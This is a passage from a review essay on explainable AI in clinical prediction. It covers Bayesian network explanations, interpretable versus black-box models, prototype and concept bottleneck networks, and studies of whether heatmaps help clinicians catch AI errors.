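The probability is 0.10 with both findings and 0.10 with neither. Only breathlessness changes the probability when each finding is added on its own, whereas only heart failure changes it when each is removed from the pair. The numbers in the table are correct, but neither ranking shows that heart failure matters because it accounts for the breathlessness.

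Removal can also miss findings that duplicate one another, a weakness that leave-one-out effects also had with long film reviews. If a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, removing either one leaves the predicted probability of breathlessness at 1, although together they raised it from 0.19. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they remove findings one at a time because the number of combinations grows exponentially and doctors in an emergency department can't wait.

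Other methods trace the paths by which evidence reaches the target. According to Kyrimi and colleagues, a program called INSITE discards a path if any variable along it barely changes. Lacave and Díez describe a method by Druzdzel and Henrion that puts each kind of step into words. In the example, the explanation would be that pneumonia and heart failure can each cause breathlessness, and that since heart failure explains the breathlessness, there is no evidence for pneumonia. This is much clearer than a ranking, though a reader might still take "no evidence for pneumonia" to mean that the patient doesn't have it.

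In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) follow each path from the evidence to the target. They describe two paths together if their joint effect differs much from the product of their separate effects. To describe explaining away, their program can first state what a finding would usually suggest and then how the other cause changes that.

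They asked 25 computer scientists and engineers to rate explanations of a small demonstration network about lung disease, and excluded four who had misunderstood or rushed the task. On a five-point scale for how well the explanation helped participants understand the answer, the new method averaged 4.1, compared with 3.15 for Kyrimi and colleagues' method and 3.24 for a plain display of the probabilities before and after. The result is encouraging, but they did not test whether participants had understood correctly. They also used the program's direct wording, not the contrasting wording designed for explaining away.

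The sentences also describe the network only approximately. Sevilla and colleagues combined the effects of the paths into a probability and compared it with the result of a standard inference method. On seven networks, the average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, and their method tended to exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The method usually ranked the probabilities correctly, but errors of this size would be serious where treatment depends on whether a risk is above or below 5%.

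Kyrimi and colleagues tested their explanations with 16 clinicians, using ten trauma cases. In 71% of the responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had considered important. Clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but the explanations didn't increase their trust in the predictions or change their planned actions. The network had been right in all ten cases, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations would expose a mistake.

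Several clinicians found the most detailed level too wordy. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level but only "partially supporting" at the third. The labels referred to different targets, coagulopathy and tissue injury, which is easy to miss. *A visual approach to explainable computerized clinical decision support* (Oeser, Gaebel and colleagues, 2020) uses linked graphical displays for a network on cancer of the larynx. Six specialists judged the design well suited to physicians' needs, which is a weaker test than measuring physicians' decisions.

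### When the tables and the graph grow

A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of their values, so three parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. Even a large hospital may have no patients for some combinations, and experts can hardly be expected to estimate so many probabilities by hand.

One solution is the noisy-OR model, which gives each cause i its own probability cᵢ of producing the effect. If the causes act independently and other, unlisted causes produce the effect with probability c₀, then

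P(effect) = 1 − (1 − c₀) × Π (1 − cᵢ)

where the product covers the causes that are present. In an example from Lacave and Díez, a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and other causes do so with probability 0.1. Someone with both a cold and an allergy then sneezes with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.991. Ten causes would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. However, the model can't represent causes that strengthen or block one another, as two drugs might.

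Large graphs are also hard to read. Some software can collapse groups of nodes into one, which simplifies the picture but hides some connections. Explanation programs also work less well on large graphs, because the number of possible paths grows very quickly with the number of nodes. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their method for networks of around 20 nodes. Kyrimi and colleagues' method is faster because it describes only variables close to the target, so in a large network it can leave out important steps further away.

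### Arrows that are not causes

Reversing an arrow in a Bayesian network can leave all the probabilities unchanged, so an arrow does not necessarily mean "causes". In the example, the arrow runs from pneumonia to fever, and 17% of patients have a fever. A second network could have an arrow from fever to pneumonia, with a probability of pneumonia of 0.47 in patients with a fever and 0.024 in those without. If the rest of the graph stays the same, the two networks give the same probability to every combination of values, so no amount of data on these variables could show which is right.

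Both networks give the same probability for every diagnostic query, so either can be used for diagnosis. The direction of the arrow matters when a doctor wants to predict the effect of an action. If the reversed arrow is read as causal, it wrongly implies that bringing down a fever with paracetamol would cut the risk of pneumonia from 47% to 2.4%.

Data can settle the direction of some arrows. Pneumonia and heart failure are independent in general but become dependent once breathlessness is known. Among graphs with the same links, only those with both arrows pointing into breathlessness predict this pattern. But the inference would fail if the records covered only people admitted for breathlessness. In those records, 10% of people with heart failure would have pneumonia, compared with 100% of those without heart failure. An algorithm would probably link the two diseases, and a reader could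 conclude that heart failure protects against pneumonia.

*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends that experts check learned graphs for false relationships, such as fever raising the white cell count. But experts can miss these errors. Reijnen and colleagues wrote that the direction of ENDORISK's arrows represented causality, yet one arrow ran from the cervical smear result to the grade of the tumour removed in surgery. Abnormal cells in a smear are a sign of the tumour and can't determine its grade. Lombaers and colleagues reversed this arrow in ENDORISK-2, along with one from the tumour's depth to its grade, to better represent how the cancer grows.

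The original arrow could still have been useful for estimating risk, but it would have been a poor guide to the effects of treatment. ENDORISK-2 also has nodes for radiotherapy and chemotherapy. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, a link between these treatments and survival may only reflect how doctors choose whom to treat.

### ENDORISK on the way to the clinic

Reijnen and colleagues tested ENDORISK on 446 Norwegian patients whose lymph nodes had been surgically removed and examined. The network predicted spread to the lymph nodes with an AUC of 0.82. Most of these patients lacked some test results, including CA-125 in 88% of cases, so this result also supports the claim that the network works with incomplete information.

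The network predicted a risk below 5% for 249 patients, 4 of whom had cancer in their lymph nodes. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 1.6%, but 1.6% is the share of the low-risk group with affected nodes. The network missed 4 of all 52 patients with affected nodes, which is a false-negative rate of 7.7%. Of the 197 patients above the cutoff, 149 had no affected nodes. High predictions are less well tested because the top risk group combined every prediction above 25%. In that group, 36% of the 70 patients had affected nodes, which is little evidence of whether a prediction of 77.7% is accurate.

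ENDORISK-2 had AUCs of 0.85 on patients from Brno and 0.86 on patients from Tübingen. Brno had also supplied patients for the original training data, so Tübingen was the more independent test. The new version performed about as well with the cheaper tissue markers as with genetic tests, so it could help hospitals that can't afford genetic testing.

Kyrimi and Marsh (2016), in *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks*, observed that researchers had built many Bayesian networks for decision support but far fewer had reached practice. One network, ENDORISK, has got further than most. Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis*, held focus groups with 41 Dutch gynaecologists and other care providers between 2019 and 2022. Most thought the network would help them counsel patients, but they expected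 the model and its percentages to be hard to explain. They asked for training, an agreed risk cutoff and a display of how each finding affected the result.

Radboud University Medical Center began a clinical trial, *Individualised Endometrial Cancer Risk Stratification by Bayesian Prediction Model (ENDORISK)*, in October 2025. The trial was recruiting that December, with plans to enrol 735 patients and finish in 2032.

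## How do the approaches compare, and does transparency cost accuracy?

A hospital could use any of the models described so far to make predictions from blood results. It has much less choice for scans, because trees, additive models and Bayesian networks need inputs that already mean something, such as a lactate level or a fever.

| | LRP on a deep network | Decision tree | Additive model | Bayesian network |
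|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader sees | Each input's share of one patient's score | The whole tree and the patient's path through it | A curve or a number of points for each feature | The graph, its tables and the updated probabilities |
| Is the explanation the model itself? | No, it is a summary that depends on the propagation rule | Yes, though a path can include unneeded tests | Yes | The graph and tables are, but an account of why an answer changed is a summary |
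| Can someone check the whole model before use? | No, only maps of sample cases | Yes, if it is small | Yes, if the curves are few and simple | The graph is easy to check, but large tables are not |
| Missing data | Something has to fill the gap, and the filler can receive relevance | Depends on the software | Developers usually fill the gap or score "missing" as its own category | The network averages over the possible values |
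| Raw images | Yes | Not usefully | Not usefully | Not usefully |

The row on images often determines which approach to use. A tree could test single pixels, but the brightness at one position means little when organs sit in slightly different places in each patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* (de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 studies of deep learning on MRI, CT and PET scans. Post hoc explanations alone were used in 54 studies, explanations built into the network alone in 17, and both in 4. LRP had a mixed record. In a study of aneurysms of the abdominal aorta, its maps of the aorta differed between the classes, as they should, but they also highlighted the spine in both classes. The network may have been biased or poorly trained, or LRP may have marked something irrelevant.

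For patient records, the row on checking the whole model matters most. A team that can read every curve may find an error like the asthma effect without suspecting it beforehand, whereas relevance maps cover only the cases someone chose to map. But the curves must be simple enough to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that standard additive models with terms for pairs of features often have shapes too irregular to check against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each term to a single smooth hill or valley.

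A Bayesian network can have an advantage when data are missing. ENDORISK, for example, still worked in a group of patients most of whom lacked one of its blood tests. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) note that most readable methods can't handle missing values by themselves. Their benchmark of 16 such methods dropped incomplete rows and columns, so its accuracy figures don't show how the methods perform with missing data, which hospitals face daily.

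### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, not on black boxes with explanations added. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be an equivalent model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

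That figure applies to explanations that imitate a model's predictions, as LIME's do for inputs similar to the case being explained. LRP doesn't predict anything, so it has no rate of agreement with the model, although its maps can still misrepresent the network.

Rudin also gives practical reasons to use readable models. A doctor who knows something that isn't in the records can see whether a readable model already includes it. Readable models also tend to need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for typing errors. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms for a score with five inputs.

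These reasons would carry less weight if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and offers a technical argument for why accurate readable models should often exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four versions of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class that comes within a small margin ε of the best:

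error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

If the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make this argument more precise in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where a small distance means the two models are nearly the same function. If the Rashomon set has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

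Noise is one reason to expect the set of near-best models to be large. If patients with identical records often have different outcomes, even the best model makes many errors, and many others come close to it. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise makes complex models overfit, so a careful analyst switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction are nearly as accurate as the best one in that class.

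Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data on loan applicants. Seven types of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, had accuracies between 70% and 74%, and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models relied on different variables. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk raised loss, a measure of error, by 18% for the boosted trees but 1% for the additive model.

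Even when a doctor can see how an additive model makes its predictions, an equally accurate model might have relied on other variables. The model's curves are therefore weak evidence of which variables matter for the disease.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also notes that the argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simpler class of models can represent the complex one well enough. Even then, the argument shows only that a good simple model exists, and someone still has to find it.

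### Objections

Images and signals are the obvious difficulty. The closeness condition fails for trees applied to raw scans, because no short list of tests on pixels behaves like a convolutional network. There may also be less noise, since a fracture is often plainly visible on an X-ray. Rudin agrees that using only a few pixels is not a sensible form of interpretability, and instead proposes networks designed to be interpretable.

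*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems don't suit readable models. It cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells*, which favours interpretable models, illustrates the dilemma with two imaginary systems for predicting cardiac arrest in intensive care. The readable one uses five variables and detects 75% of arrests, while the opaque one uses hundreds and detects 85%.

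According to the paper, such gaps often arise because too little was invested in the readable alternative. This may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that must choose between the two systems now. The example also lacks a false-alarm rate. Either system could catch more arrests by lowering its threshold, so the comparison is only fair if both raise the same number of false alarms.

Readable models can also cost more to build. Rudin formulates the search for a good tree or rule list as minimizing

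share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the model can add a leaf or rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Searching all possible models is extremely slow in the worst case, although Rudin's group solved one such problem in under a minute. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. Experts' time is probably a larger burden than computing time, since experts have to decide what would count as interpretable and help prepare the inputs. Rudin thinks the stakes justify the effort.

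Companies have another reason to prefer black boxes, because they can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for a score sheet that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it only requires them to measure the size of the trade-off.

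Lisboa (2023), in *Open your black box classifier*, describes a way to reuse work already spent on a black box. A standard statistical decomposition rewrites any function of the inputs as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms in three or more features

The developer keeps the most useful terms that involve only one or two features and fits them as a new additive model. The sum matches the original model exactly only if it includes every term. If the hospital replaces the original model with the new one, the missing terms may reduce accuracy, but they don't make the explanation unfaithful.

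A harder objection is that a readable model's inputs may come from an unreadable one. The rule "refer the patient if the lesions exceed 10 millilitres" is clear, but a neural network may have measured the lesions, and reading the rule won't reveal whether it measured the wrong thing. How much this matters depends on whether a person can check the input. A radiologist can compare an outlined lesion with the scan, but can't do the same for a "texture score" of 0.7.

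### Accuracy on patient data

The best-known test of the trade-off in medicine is a review by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. It covers 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017, with 282 comparisons of AUC between logistic regression and machine learning, mostly trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The team converted the AUCs to the logit scale, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)), because AUC can't exceed 1.

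In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. A common fault was testing a model on data already used to choose its settings or variables. Flexible models benefit more from this mistake, so it could explain much of their apparent advantage.

The estimated difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so if logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The typical study had only 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors, which suits simple models, and the review excluded images, signals and other data with very many variables. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so the result supports logistic regression more than it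 supports readable models in general.

Later medical results vary. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* and *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* each compared methods on one group of patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* averaged results over published models that predict when reopening the artery after a stroke won't help the patient. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* did the same for models that predict a complication of stomach cancer surgery. The table gives AUCs. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

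| Prediction | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | XGBoost 0.885, random forest 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.62 | Random forest 0.60, XGBoost 0.55 |
| Futile stroke treatment, average of models | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery, average of models | 0.775 | 0.846 |

None of these results settles whether transparency costs accuracy. The surgery study had 78 patients and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, so it doesn't show that the models are equivalent. The two averages compare models tested on different patients, and the advantage for machine learning in stomach surgery rests on two studies. In the readmission study, all the models predicted poorly. An earlier study of older patients with heart failure reached 0.80 with XGBoost, using laboratory results, medication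 and physical activity. The patients differed too, but better inputs may have mattered more than the type of model.

Koike's comparison includes a much larger health dataset for predicting diabetes, with 70,692 survey responses and 21 features. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825. A boosted additive model reached 0.829, or 0.831 with terms for pairs of features, and Koike's simpler model with 15 terms reached 0.824. AUC is the chance that a random person with diabetes gets a higher score than a random person without it, so going from 0.825 to 0.831 puts six more such pairs out of 1,000 in the right order. An auditor could reasonably give up that gain for curves that are easier to check.

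Results are less uniform on general tabular datasets, most of them not medical. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven types of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (2025) ranks 16 models on 51 datasets by how often they beat one another. Neural networks were the strongest single models on average after the team combined several versions of each, but this ranking doesn't show how large their lead was.

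Some accuracy gaps are large, though. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97, so switching from one readable model to the other closes most of the gap. On another, logistic regression (0.22) and the decision tree (0.45) fell well short of XGBoost (0.64), while the paper's own model, XNNTab, scored 0.63. The paper classes XNNTab as fully interpretable, but it is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to learn new features, so a reader also has to trust the meanings given to those features.

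Black boxes have also improved since the 2019 review. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight transformers pretrained to handle any kind of table on 171 datasets, eight of them clinical. The best transformer beat carefully tuned boosted trees even after they replaced half of its layers with a single linear step. This suggests that tables rarely need very deep networks, but the shortened transformer is still a black box.

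A hospital may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable model. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found XGBoost more accurate than a readable score for predicting falls, but recommends the score because it improves substantially on the current tool and fits existing routines. For ordinary patient records, the evidence suggests that choosing a transparent model often reduces accuracy only slightly, provided the developer tries several readable models. Some loss is still possible, and the only way to measure it for a particular task is to fit both kinds of model and test them on the same new patients.

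### Prototype networks for images

A prototype network keeps the convolutional layers but changes how the network reaches its final score. During training, it selects parts of training images as typical examples of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. It then compares parts of each new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities:

score for a class = Σ weight × similarity to prototype

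In an invented mammogram example, one patch has a similarity of 0.9 to a spiky-edged prototype with a weight of 2. Another has a similarity of 0.2 to a prototype of clustered calcium specks with a weight of 3. The cancer score is (0.9 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. A radiologist can look at both prototypes and see how much each one added, and the network used these same numbers to calculate the score.

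The similarity scores still come from layers that nobody can interpret. The network might give a patch a score of 0.9 because its spiky edge resembles the prototype's or because both images came from the same machine. Relevance maps have the same limitation, since they show which region influenced the output but not which feature of that region did, although a prototype at least gives the radiologist something to compare with the patch.

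Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The example is identifying birds, whose species differ in distinct parts such as the head or throat. The method may work less well for a disease that shrinks the whole brain slightly. To De Vries and colleagues, built-in explanations seemed better than post hoc ones at separating classes and finding the relevant tissue. But they found that researchers rarely checked the quality of either kind, so this impression is a weak basis for preferring built-in explanations.

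### Concept bottlenecks and hidden information

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores named concepts in the image, such as "spiky edge" or "calcium specks", and a simple model then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can correct it and recalculate the diagnosis. Experts have to spend time labelling the concepts in the training images, and the model loses accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important.

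Two of the brain studies described earlier compared ordinary networks with a simple model that used only named measurements from the scan. In multiple sclerosis, total lesion volume alone did about as well as the best network. In Alzheimer's disease, a regression on three brain volumes matched the best ordinary network and came within about 4 points of the network trained with its own relevance maps. The simple models therefore lost little or no accuracy compared with ordinary networks here. But the tests were small, and all the networks learned from a few hundred people at most. With many thousands of scans, a network might find useful signs that nobody had thought to measure.

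Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose a model uses one concept, "spiky edge", scored from 0 to 1, and calculates

log-odds of cancer = 20 × score − 17

The developer trains both parts together to predict cancer. In the training data, a hospital's marker appears more often on images of cancer, so the network learns to score a spiky edge as 0.8 without the marker and 0.9 with it. That difference raises the predicted risk from 27% to 73%. Anyone reading the model would see a single sensible concept with a positive weight, and a radiologist would take the 0.9 as a slightly clearer edge.

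Checking the concept's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because both scores correctly count as "present". Rounding every score to yes or no before the second step would remove the effect in this example, but it would discard real uncertainty about faint edges. With dozens of concepts, the network could still encode hidden information in the pattern of yes and no answers, though it would get some concepts wrong.

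Training the concept network separately, only on the radiologists' labels, removes the reward for encoding the marker to predict cancer. The marker could still affect the scores by accident, for instance if images from that hospital are sharper. A developer can test for this by adding the marker to images that lack it, leaving the edge unchanged, and checking whether the predicted risk changes.

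## Do heatmaps and other post hoc explanations help clinicians catch AI errors?

An experiment on this question needs to compare clinicians working without AI, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus an explanation. It also needs some cases in which the advice is wrong, scored separately. Without the separate score, an explanation can seem to help even if it makes clinicians worse at catching errors.

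Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. These invented figures show how many cases doctors diagnose correctly:

| | AI advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90 cases) | 81 | 87 |
| AI wrong (10 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| All 100 cases | 86 | 90 |

The explanation makes these doctors more willing to follow the AI. Their overall accuracy rises because the AI is usually right, but they now catch three of its ten errors instead of five.

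The condition without AI matters because doctors also make mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors training in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some of those doctors might have given the same wrong answer unaided, and only unaided readings of the same cases can show how many.

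### Automation bias without explanations

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how readily radiologists follow wrong advice that comes without reasons. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

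| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The two columns cover different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to grade, part of the drop would have happened without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the answers had no consequences for patients and that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens at work.

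*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the problem of unequal cases because its nine readers rated the same 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel variation as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, though with only nine readers, each group was tiny.

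Readers also miss cancers that the AI has missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers whose median sensitivity for such cancers was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. A heatmap of suspicious areas would not help in these cases, because the system has found nothing to highlight.

Training may not solve the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Another experiment in the review gave physicians the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. The bias may therefore have more to do with how doctors take advice when they are uncertain than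 with AI itself.

AI advice can still be beneficial on balance. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The challenge is to keep such benefits while helping doctors catch more of the AI's errors. In the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and teaching them how the system reaches its outputs. Explanations are meant to help with the last of these.

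### What 51 studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies that asked clinicians to evaluate explanations of AI for medical images. For each outcome, the table gives the results of the studies that measured it explicitly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

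| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first five rows look encouraging, but 33 of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Counting positive studies also ignores how large the effects were and what the researchers compared.

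In a study of neurosurgeons by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), the apparent benefit of heatmaps depends on whether they are compared with no AI or with the AI's prediction alone. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with a network's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both.

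The prediction alone produced most of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, which the review lists among the positive effects on accuracy. The heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant and equals about 7 readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan. The surgeons also saw the heatmap last, so some of that gain could have come from looking at the scan again. When the heatmap prompted them to change their decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

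Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. In one study that the review rates as low-risk, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six types of AI output and often overestimated how much they had understood. If other doctors make the same mistake, the 25 positive results on understanding partly measure how clear the explanations seemed.

The six safety tests are the only ones that bear directly on catching errors. They involved fewer than 90 clinicians altogether.

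| What clinicians saw | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Higher accuracy and better-calibrated trust |
| Similar cases | 16 | Higher accuracy |
| Prototypes and scores for named features | 6 | More confidence in right and wrong predictions alike |
| Coloured heatmaps added to predictions | 16 | No improvement in accuracy |
| SHAP and other formats | 10 | 86% compliance, even with deliberately wrong predictions |
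| Increasingly detailed explanations | 28 | Lower accuracy than with the simplest AI advice |

The 86% figure shows that clinicians relied too much on the AI, but not that the explanations caused this. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) provide stronger evidence of harm because they compared several levels of explanation. Clinicians assessing breast cancer cases saw the AI's confidence score, then a map locating the tumour, and then a more detailed map with confidence scores. The added detail left their trust unchanged, made the output harder to understand and lowered their accuracy.

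### How few of these studies used LRP

LRP barely appears in this literature. Ud Din and colleagues count 101 uses of explanation methods across the 51 studies. Of these, 45 involved gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM, two involved plain LRP, two involved a Bayesian version of LRP that adds an estimate of uncertainty, and one involved concept relevance propagation. None of the six safety tests used LRP in any form.

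The count omits the largest experiment with LRP, although the review discusses it elsewhere. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, randomly assigned 118 people to see a network's predictions explained with LRP, LIME or counterfactual images. Counterfactual images are copies of the original, altered so that the network would classify them differently. Ud Din and colleagues report that the counterfactual group scored significantly higher than the others on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

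The participants were laypeople, as the paper's full title states. The review reports this but still seems to count them among its 861 clinicians. Without them, the total would be 743. A doctor would use a relevance map to judge whether the highlighted part of a scan makes medical sense, which a layperson can't do. A counterfactual image is easier for laypeople to use because they can compare two pictures and see what changed. LRP might therefore do relatively better with radiologists, though nobody has repeated the experiment with them. All three groups also saw some kind of explanation, so the results only allow the methods to be compared with each other, not with giving no explanation.

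The clinical evidence on variants of LRP is mostly clinicians' opinions. In one study in the review, ten radiologists assessed methods for explaining a network that detects prostate lesions, including Bayesian LRP. They rated all the methods poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations, including concept relevance propagation, to gradient heatmaps. Such preferences can guide display design, but a doctor may like an explanation that doesn't help them catch errors.

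### Models biased on purpose

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative experiment on heatmaps and wrong AI advice. Regulators had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from model errors, and the study tested whether explanations do so. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

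Each clinician was to assess two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and the other three with predictions from one the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned clinicians to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with heatmaps of the X-rays (226 people).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmap contained a clue to the error, because it showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age.

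Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives these accuracies:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide enough that heatmaps could have reversed almost two-thirds of the loss or made it worse. They may have a modest benefit, but the experiment is strong evidence against relying on them as the main protection against a biased model.

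To use the clue about age, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, recognise that the relevant feature was its density, connect this with age, and conclude that the model was treating old age as pneumonia. The heatmap helped only with the first step, because it shows where the relevant feature is but not what it is. Jabbour similarly says in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

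### Heatmaps drawn by hand, and heatmaps at work

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps drawn by a senior radiologist rather than generated by a network. The radiologist marked the area of each mammogram most likely to count as abnormal. Across two studies, 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 examinations, for a total of 2,760 decisions. Eight of the 30 suggested grades were wrong, six by one point on the scale and two by two points.

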